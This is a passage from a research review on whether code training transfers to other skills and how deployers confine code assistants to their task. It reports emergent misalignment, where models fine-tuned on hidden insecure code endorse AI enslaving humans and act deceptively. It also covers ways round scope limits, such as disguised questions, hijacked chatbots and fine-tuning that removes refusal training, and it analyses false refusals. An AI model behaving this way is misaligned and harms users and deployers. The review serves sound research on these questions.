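So training on code made models clearly better at some tasks, and it changed results more than chance would. The paper's discussion goes further, claiming that code "tends to improve performance on BigBench tasks at a statistically-significant level". It also calls code helpful on balance and recommends more of it for chatbots than some popular training collections contain. A higher upper quartile doesn't support that by itself, because losses elsewhere can cancel the gains. The abstract is closer to the evidence, describing improvements in some areas and harm in others.

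The models were also small and had no conversation training. The team left comments in the code, so part of the effect of "code" may come from having English descriptions next to the programs they describe. The researchers suspect that this pairing matters.

### The order in which a model meets code and text

In *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025), a larger study from about the same time, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained 64 models, most with 470 million parameters and some with 2.8 billion. They tested reasoning in ordinary language (11 benchmarks, on tasks such as completing a sentence sensibly), knowledge of the world (two sets of factual questions) and programming. For the smaller models, they used only tests on which every model did better than guessing, which avoids the problem with Petty's yes-or-no questions.

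Six of the models each trained on 200 billion tokens with a different share of code. Reasoning scores were highest at 25% code, where they were 3.4% higher than with no code. (The paper's figures are relative, so a rise from 50 points to 51.7 counts as 3.4%.) They did not fall much until the share of code passed 75%, but the model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the one trained with none. Knowledge scores fell as the share of code rose, and were 3.4% lower than with no code at 25%, 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower at 100%.

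This agrees well with the findings of Petty and colleagues. In both studies, a moderate amount of code helps with tasks that need structure or several steps, too much code undoes some of the benefit, and factual knowledge suffers. These findings also fit the Qwen2.5-Coder results, where adding text to pure code sharply raised knowledge scores.

The most striking gains came from changing the order of training. Aryabumi and colleagues trained some models on code, or on equal parts of code and text, and then continued with 200 billion tokens of text containing about 10% code. They compared these with a model trained on text alone:

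| Training | Reasoning, compared with text alone |
|---|---|
| Half code throughout | 3.2% higher |
| Half code, then mostly text | 8.2% higher |
| All code, then mostly text | 8.8% higher |

A model trained first only on code ended up better at reasoning in English than one trained on English throughout. This result is the strongest evidence here for transfer, because reasoning scores rose even though code replaced a large amount of the text.

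The abstract also claims that code improves world knowledge, but the gain of about 4% was in the model trained first on half code and then on mostly text. The model trained on half code throughout did worse than the text-only model, by roughly 15% if we combine the paper's figures. The figures conflict for the model that began with pure code. One comparison puts it about 14% below the text-only model, and another puts the two level.

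Aryabumi and colleagues also had a language model compare answers to 200 open-ended requests unrelated to code. Two models trained with code each beat the text-only model more often than they lost to it, by 6.6 percentage points. That is about 13 requests, a difference that could easily be luck.

### Does the benefit come from the programs or from the English around them?

The English in repositories might explain some of the improvement in reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues varied the contents of the "code" in ways that help test this, although they were studying data quality.

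"To Code, or Not To Code?" used a model trained entirely on code as a baseline, then replaced 15% of the training code with material from around code, such as discussions of bugs, StackExchange threads and notebooks. Reasoning in ordinary language improved by 6.3%, while programming performance fell by 9.4%. Replacing 20% of the code with markup, such as web page files and Markdown, improved reasoning by 2.8%. In these runs, the English around the code helped reasoning more than the code it replaced.

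A third replacement did better than either of those. The team swapped 10% of the code for machine-made Python problems with formally verified solutions, which raised reasoning performance by 9% and programming performance by 44.9%. Because the new material was mostly about programs, this result favours transfer from code to other text. But the material was also unusually clean, and it may have included some English. According to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, the team generated each solution from a problem statement.

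Removing the comments from the code would separate the two explanations, but neither study did this. The results so far suggest that both contribute.

It is also uncertain whether these gains hold in models hundreds of times larger. Aryabumi and colleagues found that their models ranked in the same order at 2.8 billion parameters as at 470 million. VentureBeat quotes them as expecting the pattern to continue, but they lacked the resources to check. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which has 236 billion parameters, shows the better reasoning and poorer factual recall that the small models' results would lead us to expect, but its extra training makes it supporting evidence at best.

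### Rewarding a model for correct code

Research since 2025 has shifted towards reinforcement learning. Transfer from code to other text is easier to isolate with this method than with pretraining on repositories, because rewarding a model for working programs gives it no new prose to imitate. If its answers in ordinary English still improve, the cause is more likely to be something it learned while solving programming problems.

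Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Meta's general assistant. They collected about 11 million proposed code changes from GitHub and selected those that fixed a reported bug. The model received the bug report and the relevant files, reasoned about the problem and wrote a fix. Its reward was the similarity between its fix and the one the programmers had accepted, on a scale from 0 to 1, or −1 if the answer was in the wrong format. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same assistant on written examples that included general conversation as well as code.

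| Test | Original assistant | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Competition mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Competition mathematics, looser format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU | 86.49 | 85.26 | 86.82 |

Most of the 10.5-point gain in mathematics came from formatting answers as instructed. Under strict marking, an answer counts only if it appears after a set phrase, and only the model with reinforcement learning did this consistently. When the researchers also accepted another common way of marking the answer, the gain shrank to 2.8 points, which is still an improvement from training that included no mathematics problems. The gain on MMLU, a third of a point, is too small to support the paper's claim that general language understanding improved, but it does show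 that 1,600 steps of training on bug fixes did no visible damage to the model's knowledge.

A scoring model trained on code can also help outside programming. *ReST-RL* (2025) describes a method in which one model writes an answer step by step and a second, trained only on programs, estimates how promising each partial answer is. With the second model guiding it, Qwen3-8B, an open general model, solved 82.8% of MATH problems, up from 78.0%. The gains were smaller on harder mathematics (0.4 points) and graduate-level science questions (1.1 points). The researchers call these results preliminary.

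### Subjects that resemble programming, and subjects that do not

Mathematics is an easy test of transfer from code because, like programming, it has exact rules and answers that are right or wrong. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also used knowledge tests, which covered medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. It first compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning on code alone, models gained 9.5 points on programming and 15.4 on mathematics. Models trained on code, mathematics or both lost an average of 0.3 points on the knowledge tests.

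Those averages combine widely varying results. Five of the 18 models were trained only on code. Two gained 25 points or more on programming, and another two got worse at it. Outside programming, one gained 24 points and another lost 23. The models also differ in their starting points and training methods, so an average over five of them is weak evidence of what training on code does.

Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters in the same way, each on 40,000 problems. The copy trained on code got better at programming and significantly worse at the knowledge tests. The copy trained on questions from other subjects, with mathematics and programming removed, also got significantly worse at those tests. The harm may therefore come from rewarding a small model in this way, whatever the subject.

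*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable pattern in larger models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers used 3,000 training examples from each of six areas. Code, mathematics and science benefited from training on each other. Models improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program does only when trained on that particular task. The researchers think that pretraining covers the first three areas heavily, so a model already has the skills and needs little further training to use them. Their method slightly favours finding broad gains, because for each run they kept the version of the model with the best average over all the tests.

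Oddly, practice in writing programs did not help a model predict what programs do, although practice in fixing bugs helped Llama a lot with nearly the same skill. The starting model may explain the difference. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave identical mathematics training to a Qwen model and a Gemma model, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many unrelated tests. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming but did not improve its performance in every area.

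Transfer also seems to run more easily from mathematics to code than the other way. Hu and colleagues saw this in their controlled runs, and *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in small models trained to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics improved their choices among programs, but training on programs did little for mathematics. One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that tests are an unreliable measure of correctness, since a faulty program can pass a short set of them.

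### Larger models trained on agent work

The newest and largest experiment tested only work in code repositories and at the command line, so it doesn't show whether the trained model writes a better report. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Most required the model to change a real software project, and gave it zero reward if it broke anything that already worked. The model improved on all six benchmarks, for example from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks.

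Mehta and colleagues think the model learned a way of finishing work rather than new knowledge of programming, and this could well apply to reports. Before the training, its failures on one benchmark were mostly near misses, with half of the failed attempts still passing at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On tasks it newly solved, the trained model covered the whole specification, checked its work against the requirements and kept track of what must not change.

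Their group has some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to software. In earlier work, they trained a model on long office tasks that involved no software engineering, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. If the score rose because habits of careful work carry over, those habits may also carry over from software to office work. That would matter for people who use coding agents to prepare contracts and budgets, but none of these studies has measured whether it happens.

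### When insecure code makes a model malicious

Training on code can change how a model behaves towards its users, as well as how well it does other tasks. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write programs with security holes without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting models asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a later version of the work as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

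Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), reports that GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the main experiment, rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning but did so more than 80% of the time afterward. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and the original model never did.

The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the conversational version of one of Alibaba's code models. A code model therefore has behaviour outside programming that can go wrong, even if its owner intends it only for writing code.

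Two control experiments narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, so training on code alone doesn't explain it. The effect also didn't appear when the training data contained the same kind of insecure code but presented it as educational, in reply to users who had asked for it. It depended on the assistant slipping security holes into the work of someone who hadn't asked for them. A referee singles out the second control when summarizing the main result in the journal's *Peer Review File*.

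### Why the bad behaviour spreads

Betley's team suggest, according to Nature Asia, that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that kind of behaviour in others. This describes the result more than it explains it, but it fits the view that a model infers from a text what kind of document it is continuing. Code with hidden security holes is also evidence about its writer. If fine-tuning on such code makes the model more likely to infer a writer who harms people, that will affect its answers about marriage or money too. Insecure code that a teacher supplies for a class gives no such evidence, which would explain the result of the educational control.

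The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment", meaning the earlier training that made the assistant well behaved. Erosion may be part of the explanation, but fine-tuning on secure code, as in the controls, should also erode that training. Erosion alone therefore has trouble explaining why the insecure examples in particular do the damage.

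A third explanation is that the model learns whichever rule is easiest. It could satisfy the fine-tuning with a narrow rule, such as "write insecure code and otherwise behave normally", or a general one, such as "be harmful". Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about later research, reports that the general rule fits the training data better and is more stable when researchers disturb the model slightly. It also reports that separate training runs arrived at the same internal representation of the general rule. If these findings hold up, the model learns the general rule because it is easier to reach.

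The explanations are compatible, and Betley and colleagues write that many aspects of the mechanism remain unresolved. According to Intelligibberish, the researchers surveyed AI safety specialists beforehand, and the specialists failed to predict the result.

The 20% rate of misaligned answers applies to questions that the researchers selected, so it is not an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The training data were also extreme, consisting of code with hidden flaws. Ordinary repositories contain plenty of code that is insecure by accident, mixed with a great deal of sound code, and these experiments don't show that training on them has a similar effect.

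### Behaviour can spread without any new ability

The insecure-code result shouldn't count as evidence for transfer, because fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's willingness, in the sense used for code assistants, and not its ability. The model could already write English sentences about enslaving humanity, since it had learned from text that includes many such stories. Fine-tuning changed which sentences it produced in response to ordinary questions.

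The gains from reinforcement learning are harder to classify, and some of them are changes in behaviour too. About three quarters of Llama's improvement in mathematics under strict marking came from following the answer format. Researchers can test for new ability by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If the model has only become more likely to use a method it could already use, it will do better on its first attempt but won't solve more problems when given a thousand attempts at each.

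Cheng, Huang and colleagues made this comparison with 1,024 attempts per problem. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the trained model did better than the original on a single attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024. After training in mathematics, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different methods per question, down from 3.24, although about an eighth of its answers used a method that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original. One exception was a planning task that the original model almost never solved, where the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%, an increase that is hard to explain by habit alone.

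The pretraining experiments are better evidence that training on code creates new ability, because those models started untrained. When a model trained first on pure code later reasons better in English than one trained only on text, the code cannot have brought out a skill the model already had.

Tests of ability can also miss a change in behaviour. MMLU records which option a model picks, so a model could keep its score while its advice to users became hostile. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on its own code would need to read the assistant's answers to ordinary questions to see whether they had changed.

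## Keeping a code assistant to code by instructions, filters and refusal training

A company that sells a code assistant may prefer that it not answer ordinary questions at all. General answers cost money to generate, and customers may blame the company for bad ones. Scope control is any measure meant to keep a deployed model to its stated task. Most such measures leave the model's general ability in place and try to make it decline other requests. (Removing the other abilities from the model is a separate approach.)

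Businesses have had the reverse problem with customer-service chatbots that write code. In December 2023 Chris White, a software engineer, was browsing the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, for cars when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. To find out how general it was, he asked it for a Python script, according to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*. VentureBeat reports that the script was to solve the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that the chatbot wrote it. Other visitors soon joined in. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), the head of Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, first learned of trouble from an automated alert about unusual traffic.

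Something similar happened more recently at the restaurant chain Chipotle. *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026) reports that in March developers found that Pepper, a chatbot for ordering food, would answer complex coding questions and write Python. One developer then built software that used Pepper as a free language model, and another connected it to an open-source coding tool. Chipotle soon changed its product to stop this.

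### The task and its two error rates

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) defines the task with two sets of requests, those the model should accept and those it should refuse. Good scope control brings the refusal rate close to 0% on the first set and close to 100% on the second. It should also leave the quality of the accepted answers unchanged, so a code assistant that learns to refuse requests for recipes should still write code as well as before.

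A developer therefore has to measure two error rates. The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant refuses, and the miss rate is the share of off-topic requests that it answers. The two are easy to misread side by side, because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose that a code assistant receives 10,000 requests and 5% of them are off-topic:

| Kind of request | Number | Error rate | Errors |
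|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 9,500 | 2% refused | 190 |
| Off-topic | 500 | 20% answered | 100 |

The assistant's miss rate is ten times its false-refusal rate, but it makes nearly twice as many false refusals as misses. Of the 590 requests it refuses, 400 are off-topic and 190 are legitimate programming requests, so almost a third of its refusals are wrong.

The balance between misses and false refusals depends on how many requests are off-topic. At these error rates, the two are equally common when about 9% of requests are off-topic. If a quarter were off-topic, there would be 500 misses and only 150 false refusals. The errors also differ in how serious they are. A false refusal interrupts a paying customer's work, while a miss may only give someone a free recipe. But a company worried about its assistant giving medical advice might reasonably accept many false refusals to prevent one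 miss.

### Requests on the boundary

These rates are meaningful only if people can agree on which requests are legitimate, which is often difficult for a code assistant. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which builds coding tests from conversations between users and assistants, has a language model apply two written rules. The broader rule counts a conversation as programming-related if it involves code requests, debugging, code review, explanations of algorithms or similar tasks. The narrower one requires a request to write or modify code. The paper uses these rules to select test material, but a company limiting a code assistant would need similar ones.

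Here is how the two rules might treat five invented requests, with a third column for whether the request serves a software project:

| Request | Related to programming? | Writes or modifies code? | Serves a software project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A README for a new library | Yes | No | Yes |
| A commit message (the note that describes a saved change) | Yes | No | Yes |
| A cover letter for a job, in LaTeX | Doubtful | Yes, in form | No |
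| How air resistance grows with speed, for a simulation | Not from the question alone | No | Yes |
| A poem to use as test data for a line-wrapping function | Doubtful | No | Yes |

If the aim is to support software work, the narrow rule gets all five wrong. An assistant following it would refuse the README and the commit message, which programmers write all the time, and accept the cover letter because LaTeX is a kind of code. The broad rule gets the first two right but is unclear about the others. Going by purpose gives the answer most programmers would want in each case, but the purpose is often missing from the request. The question about air resistance could come from a school physics exercise, and an assistant could tell only from the open project or the earlier conversation. The classifier in *Conv-to-Bench* receives only the conversation's first message, and editor settings that go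 by file type use even less information.

Many other parts of a programmer's job involve writing. Programmers write error messages, release notes and replies to bug reports, explain delays to managers, and may need to translate an app's menus into French. A model uses the same command of English or French for these tasks as it would for a letter to a landlord, so no rule based on topic or form will cleanly separate them from general writing.

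False refusals are likely to cluster among legitimate requests for prose. If 950 of the 9,500 legitimate requests in the example ask for prose, and these account for 152 of the 190 false refusals, the assistant refuses 16% of legitimate prose requests but only 0.4% of the rest. A developer who tested the assistant only on coding problems would measure the 0.4% rate and conclude that it rarely refused legitimate requests of any kind.

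### Instructions and separate filters

The simplest control is a system prompt, the instructions that a deployer places before the user's messages. Yunis and colleagues used one that lists the permitted tasks and tells the model to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." A deployer can write one in a minute and change it without retraining the model. But the prompt is only more input text, and earlier fine-tuning trained the model to answer almost any question.

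Models may also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found that models followed even a single constraint less accurately in longer conversations, with drops of more than 11%. When models had to follow several constraints at once, accuracy fell by more than 40%. Users set these constraints, so the result is only indirect evidence about a deployer's topic limits. It is still a concern for coding agents, whose conversations grow with every file they read and command they run.

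A deployer can instead use a separate classifier to label each request as on-topic or off-topic before the model answers. The classifier in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) takes the system prompt and the user's request together and estimates the probability that the request is outside the scope the prompt describes. Because it takes the scope from the prompt, the same classifier can serve a bank's chatbot and a code assistant.

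A company has no real requests to train on before it launches a product, so the team had GPT-4o write more than 2 million pairs of system prompts and requests, half of them off-topic. They then compared several methods on about 17,000 held-out pairs. Precision is the share of refusals that are correct, and recall is the share of off-topic requests that the method catches. The last two columns below convert their results to the example of 10,000 requests, assuming that the held-out pairs were also half off-topic:

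| Method | Precision | Recall | Legitimate requests refused (of 9,500) | Off-topic requests answered (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 99% | 99% | 95 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to label each request | 95% | 99% | 495 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to refuse | 94% | 97% | 590 | 15 |
| Similarity in meaning between prompt and request | 97% | 42% | 125 | 290 |

GPT-4o's precision of 94% depends on half the requests being off-topic. If only 5% were, more than half of its refusals would be mistakes, and the fine-tuned classifier's precision would fall from 99% to about 84%. A company choosing a filter should therefore test it on a realistic mixture of requests.

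The deployer can also choose how high a request's estimated probability of being off-topic must be before the assistant refuses it. A higher threshold reduces false refusals but lets more off-topic requests through. The classifier should be fast enough even for code completion, since each check took about 0.03 seconds on a modest graphics chip and JetBrains allowed half a second for Mellum.

The test was probably easier than real use. A language model wrote both the training and the test requests, and many of the off-topic ones had nothing to do with the chatbot's job, such as a request for a Python program sent to a healthcare policy chatbot. The classifiers did about as well on requests written by other language models, but those requests were also synthetic. Chua and colleagues say their method suits well-defined tasks best, and they list code generation and long conversations among the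 complications of real deployments.

This kind of filter suits narrow subjects best. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. A language model checks whether each message is on-topic before the assistant searches the documentation. The filter accepts greetings and questions about submissions, data formats and methods in structural biology, and rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam. If a question passes the filter but the documentation doesn't cover it, the assistant is meant to say so and refer the user to a person or another resource. A sales pitch is easy to distinguish from a question about protein structures, but a code assistant also gets requests that are harder to classify, such as a cover letter in LaTeX.

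When a boundary is hard to draw, developers can train a classifier on borderline cases. *BARRED* (2026) presents a way to generate them. The method divides the subject into many aspects so that the examples cover all of it, and has language models debate whether each borderline example has the right label. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on these examples matched or beat much larger general models on four tasks, including enforcing rules in conversations and checking the output of agents. The method starts from a written specification of the task, so a company would still have to decide whether its code assistant should write a poem for use as test data.

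### Training the model to refuse

Fine-tuning builds the limit into the model. The developer pairs legitimate requests with good answers and off-topic requests with refusals, then trains the model to produce the matching response.

In an early demonstration, *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia had language models write 1,080 conversations in nine fields, such as banking and travel, and add remarks that changed the subject. For example, a user booking a flight asks how to get a pilot's licence. One 43-billion-parameter model declined 23% of such remarks before fine-tuning and 99% afterward. The test conversations were about banking, which the researchers had left out of the training data, so the model had learned something more general than a list of forbidden subjects. It still answered nearly all the on-topic messages.

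When two experts in dialogue systems wrote the distracting remarks, all the general-purpose models did considerably worse and the fine-tuned ones slightly worse. Sreedhar and colleagues found that the machine-written remarks had been too simple. Classifiers trained on synthetic requests could likewise do worse on requests written by people.

Preference training pairs each request with a preferred response and a rejected one. A refusal is preferred to a good answer when the request is off-topic, and the order is reversed when the request is legitimate. Yunis and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, DPO also uses examples of responses to avoid.

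A probe is a small classifier that leaves the model unchanged and works from its internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Yunis and colleagues averaged the activations at each layer, joined the averages into one list, and trained a small neural network to label the request from that list. A probe resembles a separate filter, but it can use the main model's processing of the request.

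Circuit breakers change the model's internal representations more drastically. Other researchers had developed the method to block dangerous requests, and Yunis and colleagues adapted it to off-topic ones. Write h(x) for the original model's representation of a request x, and h′(x) for its representation after training. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

penalty on legitimate requests = ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖²

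penalty on off-topic requests = max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x)))

The first penalty grows with any change in how the model represents a legitimate request. The second is high when the new representation of an off-topic request points in the same direction as the old one, and falls to zero once the two are at right angles. After this training, the model can no longer process an off-topic request in the usual way. It often repeats the same token, so a user who asks for a recipe may get garbled text instead of a polite refusal.

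### How the methods compared

Yunis and colleagues tested all these methods except the separate filter. In the experiment closest to a code assistant, they tried to limit Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general model, to mathematics and programming. The training data had 2,048 legitimate requests and 2,048 off-topic ones from six categories, including summarising articles and writing stories. The researchers then measured refusals of new requests from those six categories and of unfamiliar kinds of request, which, going by their list of data sets, were exam-style questions and general requests such as recipes. Every method included the system prompt.

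| Method | Legitimate requests refused | Familiar off-topic requests refused | Unfamiliar off-topic requests refused | Quality of legitimate answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 16% | 33% | 28% | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% | 0.26 |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% | 0.23 |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% | – |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 26% | 100% | 64% | 0.27 |

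All the trained methods handled familiar off-topic requests well. Unfamiliar requests matter more in practice, because no developer can anticipate everything users will ask. The system prompt caught 28% of the unfamiliar requests, fine-tuning about half, and circuit breakers nearly all.

Circuit breakers look less attractive when false refusals are also counted. If these rates held in the example of 10,000 requests, and all the off-topic requests were unfamiliar, circuit breakers would miss only 20 of them but refuse 1,520 legitimate requests. A probe would miss 35 and wrongly refuse 380. Preference training would make the fewest errors in total, missing 110 and wrongly refusing 95. Fine-tuning would miss 240 and refuse almost no legitimate requests.

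Most of the false refusals with circuit breakers probably came from the system prompt. The prompt alone also led the model to refuse 16% of legitimate requests, and circuit-breaker training is designed to preserve the model's existing behaviour on such requests. A better prompt or a stronger model might lower this rate. Fine-tuning also trained the model on correct answers to the permitted tasks, which explains the gain in quality.

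In this experiment, "programming" meant working out the result of a function described in words, not writing a program. The researchers measured quality by how closely the answers' wording matched reference answers, which is a crude measure. They counted a circuit-breaker response as a refusal if it contained the repetitive text that the method tends to produce. The rates also varied widely around their averages, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points for the system prompt's 28% and 25 points for fine-tuning's 52%. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the exact figures.

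### Why refusal examples need variety

In further experiments, Yunis and colleagues kept the number of off-topic examples at 2,048 but drew them from a growing range of tasks. Fine-tuned models became much better at refusing unfamiliar requests as the variety increased. Circuit breakers worked better than fine-tuning when there was little variety, but tended to get worse as it increased. The number of examples mattered less, as most methods worked quite well with as few as 128. A developer would do better with 2,000 examples covering letters, recipes, homework and holiday plans than with 2,000 recipes.

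The researchers conclude that fine-tuning gives the best results when varied examples are available, but this needs some qualification for code assistants. In the mathematics and programming experiment, a model fine-tuned to refuse examples from six categories still answered about half of the unfamiliar requests. Six categories may not be enough to prepare a model for everything the public will ask of it.

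Some of their results on fine boundaries are more encouraging. In one test the model had to summarise news articles but refuse other summaries, and in another it had to judge the sentiment of only one kind of text. All the trained methods appeared to do well when the training data included these near misses. A company could likewise train a code assistant on README requests to accept and cover letter requests to refuse. However, the near misses in the study came from different data sets than the permitted requests, which probably made the two easier to tell apart than requests that differ only in purpose.

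Yunis and colleagues also tested deliberate attempts to get around the limits. System prompts and fine-tuning worked poorly against these attempts. Circuit breakers and probes did better, though probes still refused too many legitimate requests, and the researchers judged that no method was close to perfect. They found that fine-tuning and preference training mainly changed the model's representation of the last part of a prompt, while circuit breakers changed it throughout, which may partly explain why circuit breakers did better. But circuit breakers were hard to tune, and small differences in training length could change the results a great deal.

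### Newer models given a purpose

Mistral-7B was a small model, and later models follow a system prompt much more reliably. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote detailed system prompts for 21 assistants with specific jobs, such as helping with human resources or scheduling medical appointments. They tested each one on 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 exam questions that had nothing to do with its job. They also tested disguised versions of the exam questions. These are some of the results in English, without any extra training:

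| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24 billion) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
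| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

With a detailed prompt, the strongest models of 2025 refused at least 95% of plain off-topic questions and accepted about 95% or more of legitimate ones. The 28% from Mistral-7B is therefore a poor guide to how well a system prompt can work with a strong model. Disguising the questions sharply lowered refusal rates for most of the other models. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead answered most plain exam questions and refused most disguised ones, which shows that the refusal rate for one kind of question is hard to predict from the rate for the other.

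The study combines the rates into a single score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. This score can mislead anyone choosing a model for ordinary users. Mistral scores 80.0 and Qwen3 scores 77.8. But in the example of 10,000 requests, where the only off-topic questions are undisguised, Mistral would refuse about 2,550 legitimate requests and Qwen3 about 90, and neither would answer more than a few of the off-topic questions. Mistral's score is higher because it refuses more of the disguised questions, which may be rare among people who want help with their code.

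Models that reason at length before answering were no better at staying on topic. Qwen3 models refused an average of 50% of plain off-topic questions in English in reasoning mode, compared with 74% without reasoning. The 30-billion-parameter model was an exception, as its reasoning version refused almost everything off-topic. Coding agents generally rely on reasoning, so a developer would need to test the exact model and mode the agent uses.

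One failure can also lead to others in the same conversation. After Llama 3.3, in the human resources role, answered a disguised question, its refusal rate on plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. This favors a separate filter that checks each request without the earlier conversation. The drawback for programmers is that a question about air resistance, for example, may make sense only in light of earlier messages.

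Adding a short reminder of the system prompt after the user's message made some models much better at refusing disguised questions. Llama 3.3's refusal rate on these questions rose from 4% to 85%, and it still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. GPT-5's refusal rate rose less, from 63% to 73%. But with the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 57% of legitimate questions, down from 97%, a drop that a company would miss if it measured only refusals of off-topic requests.

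Lei and colleagues also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activations while it runs. After a search for the best layer and strength in each case, steering raised the combined score by 3 to 17 points on three smaller models in two roles. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies the idea to models that take images as well as text, and reports that it balances refusing out-of-scope requests with avoiding excessive refusals better than competing methods do. With steering, a deployer can give the same model different limits in different products without training it separately for each.

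Testing shows only how a system handled the requests that someone tried. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for guaranteeing an upper limit on the probability that a system will produce text outside its domain, even when users try to make it do so. The paper reports tight limits with little increase in refusals. For a code assistant, the domain would have to include READMEs, commit messages and replies to bug reports, so the guarantee would still allow a good deal of ordinary English.

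## Removing other abilities from the model instead of refusing

Instructions, filters and trained refusals leave a model able to do the things it declines to do. A developer can instead try to produce a model that lacks the unwanted ability. It can be hard to tell from a single reply whether a model has an ability. For example, a model may refuse to give a recipe even though it has learned thousands, and one that has learned nothing about cooking may still confidently give a recipe that doesn't work.

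Further training is better than conversation at revealing whether a model lacks an ability or just doesn't show it. If a few hundred training steps are enough for a model to write good recipes, it almost certainly had most of the knowledge already. *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to suppress an ability during pretraining, measures how much training on the suppressed subject a model needs before it matches a model trained without restrictions. Many trained refusals would do badly on such a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, recounts the argument that safety fine-tuning often adds only a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

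### Why it matters who controls the weights

Refusals may be enough for a company that hosts its own code assistant. Users reach the model only through the company's software, so the company can check each request, watch for attempts to get around the limits and fix whatever fails. It loses this control if it publishes the model's weights, the files that hold its parameters. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the system prompt or the separate filter, and can fine-tune it to stop refusing. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the developer also can no longer easily monitor use or update the safeguards.

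A hosted service that lets customers fine-tune its model takes on part of the same risk, even if no customer means harm. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested models protected by circuit breakers, which scramble a model's processing of unwanted requests. The protection quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that fine-tuned a restricted assistant on its own manuals might lift the restriction by accident.

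### Whether a network can learn a narrow skill alone

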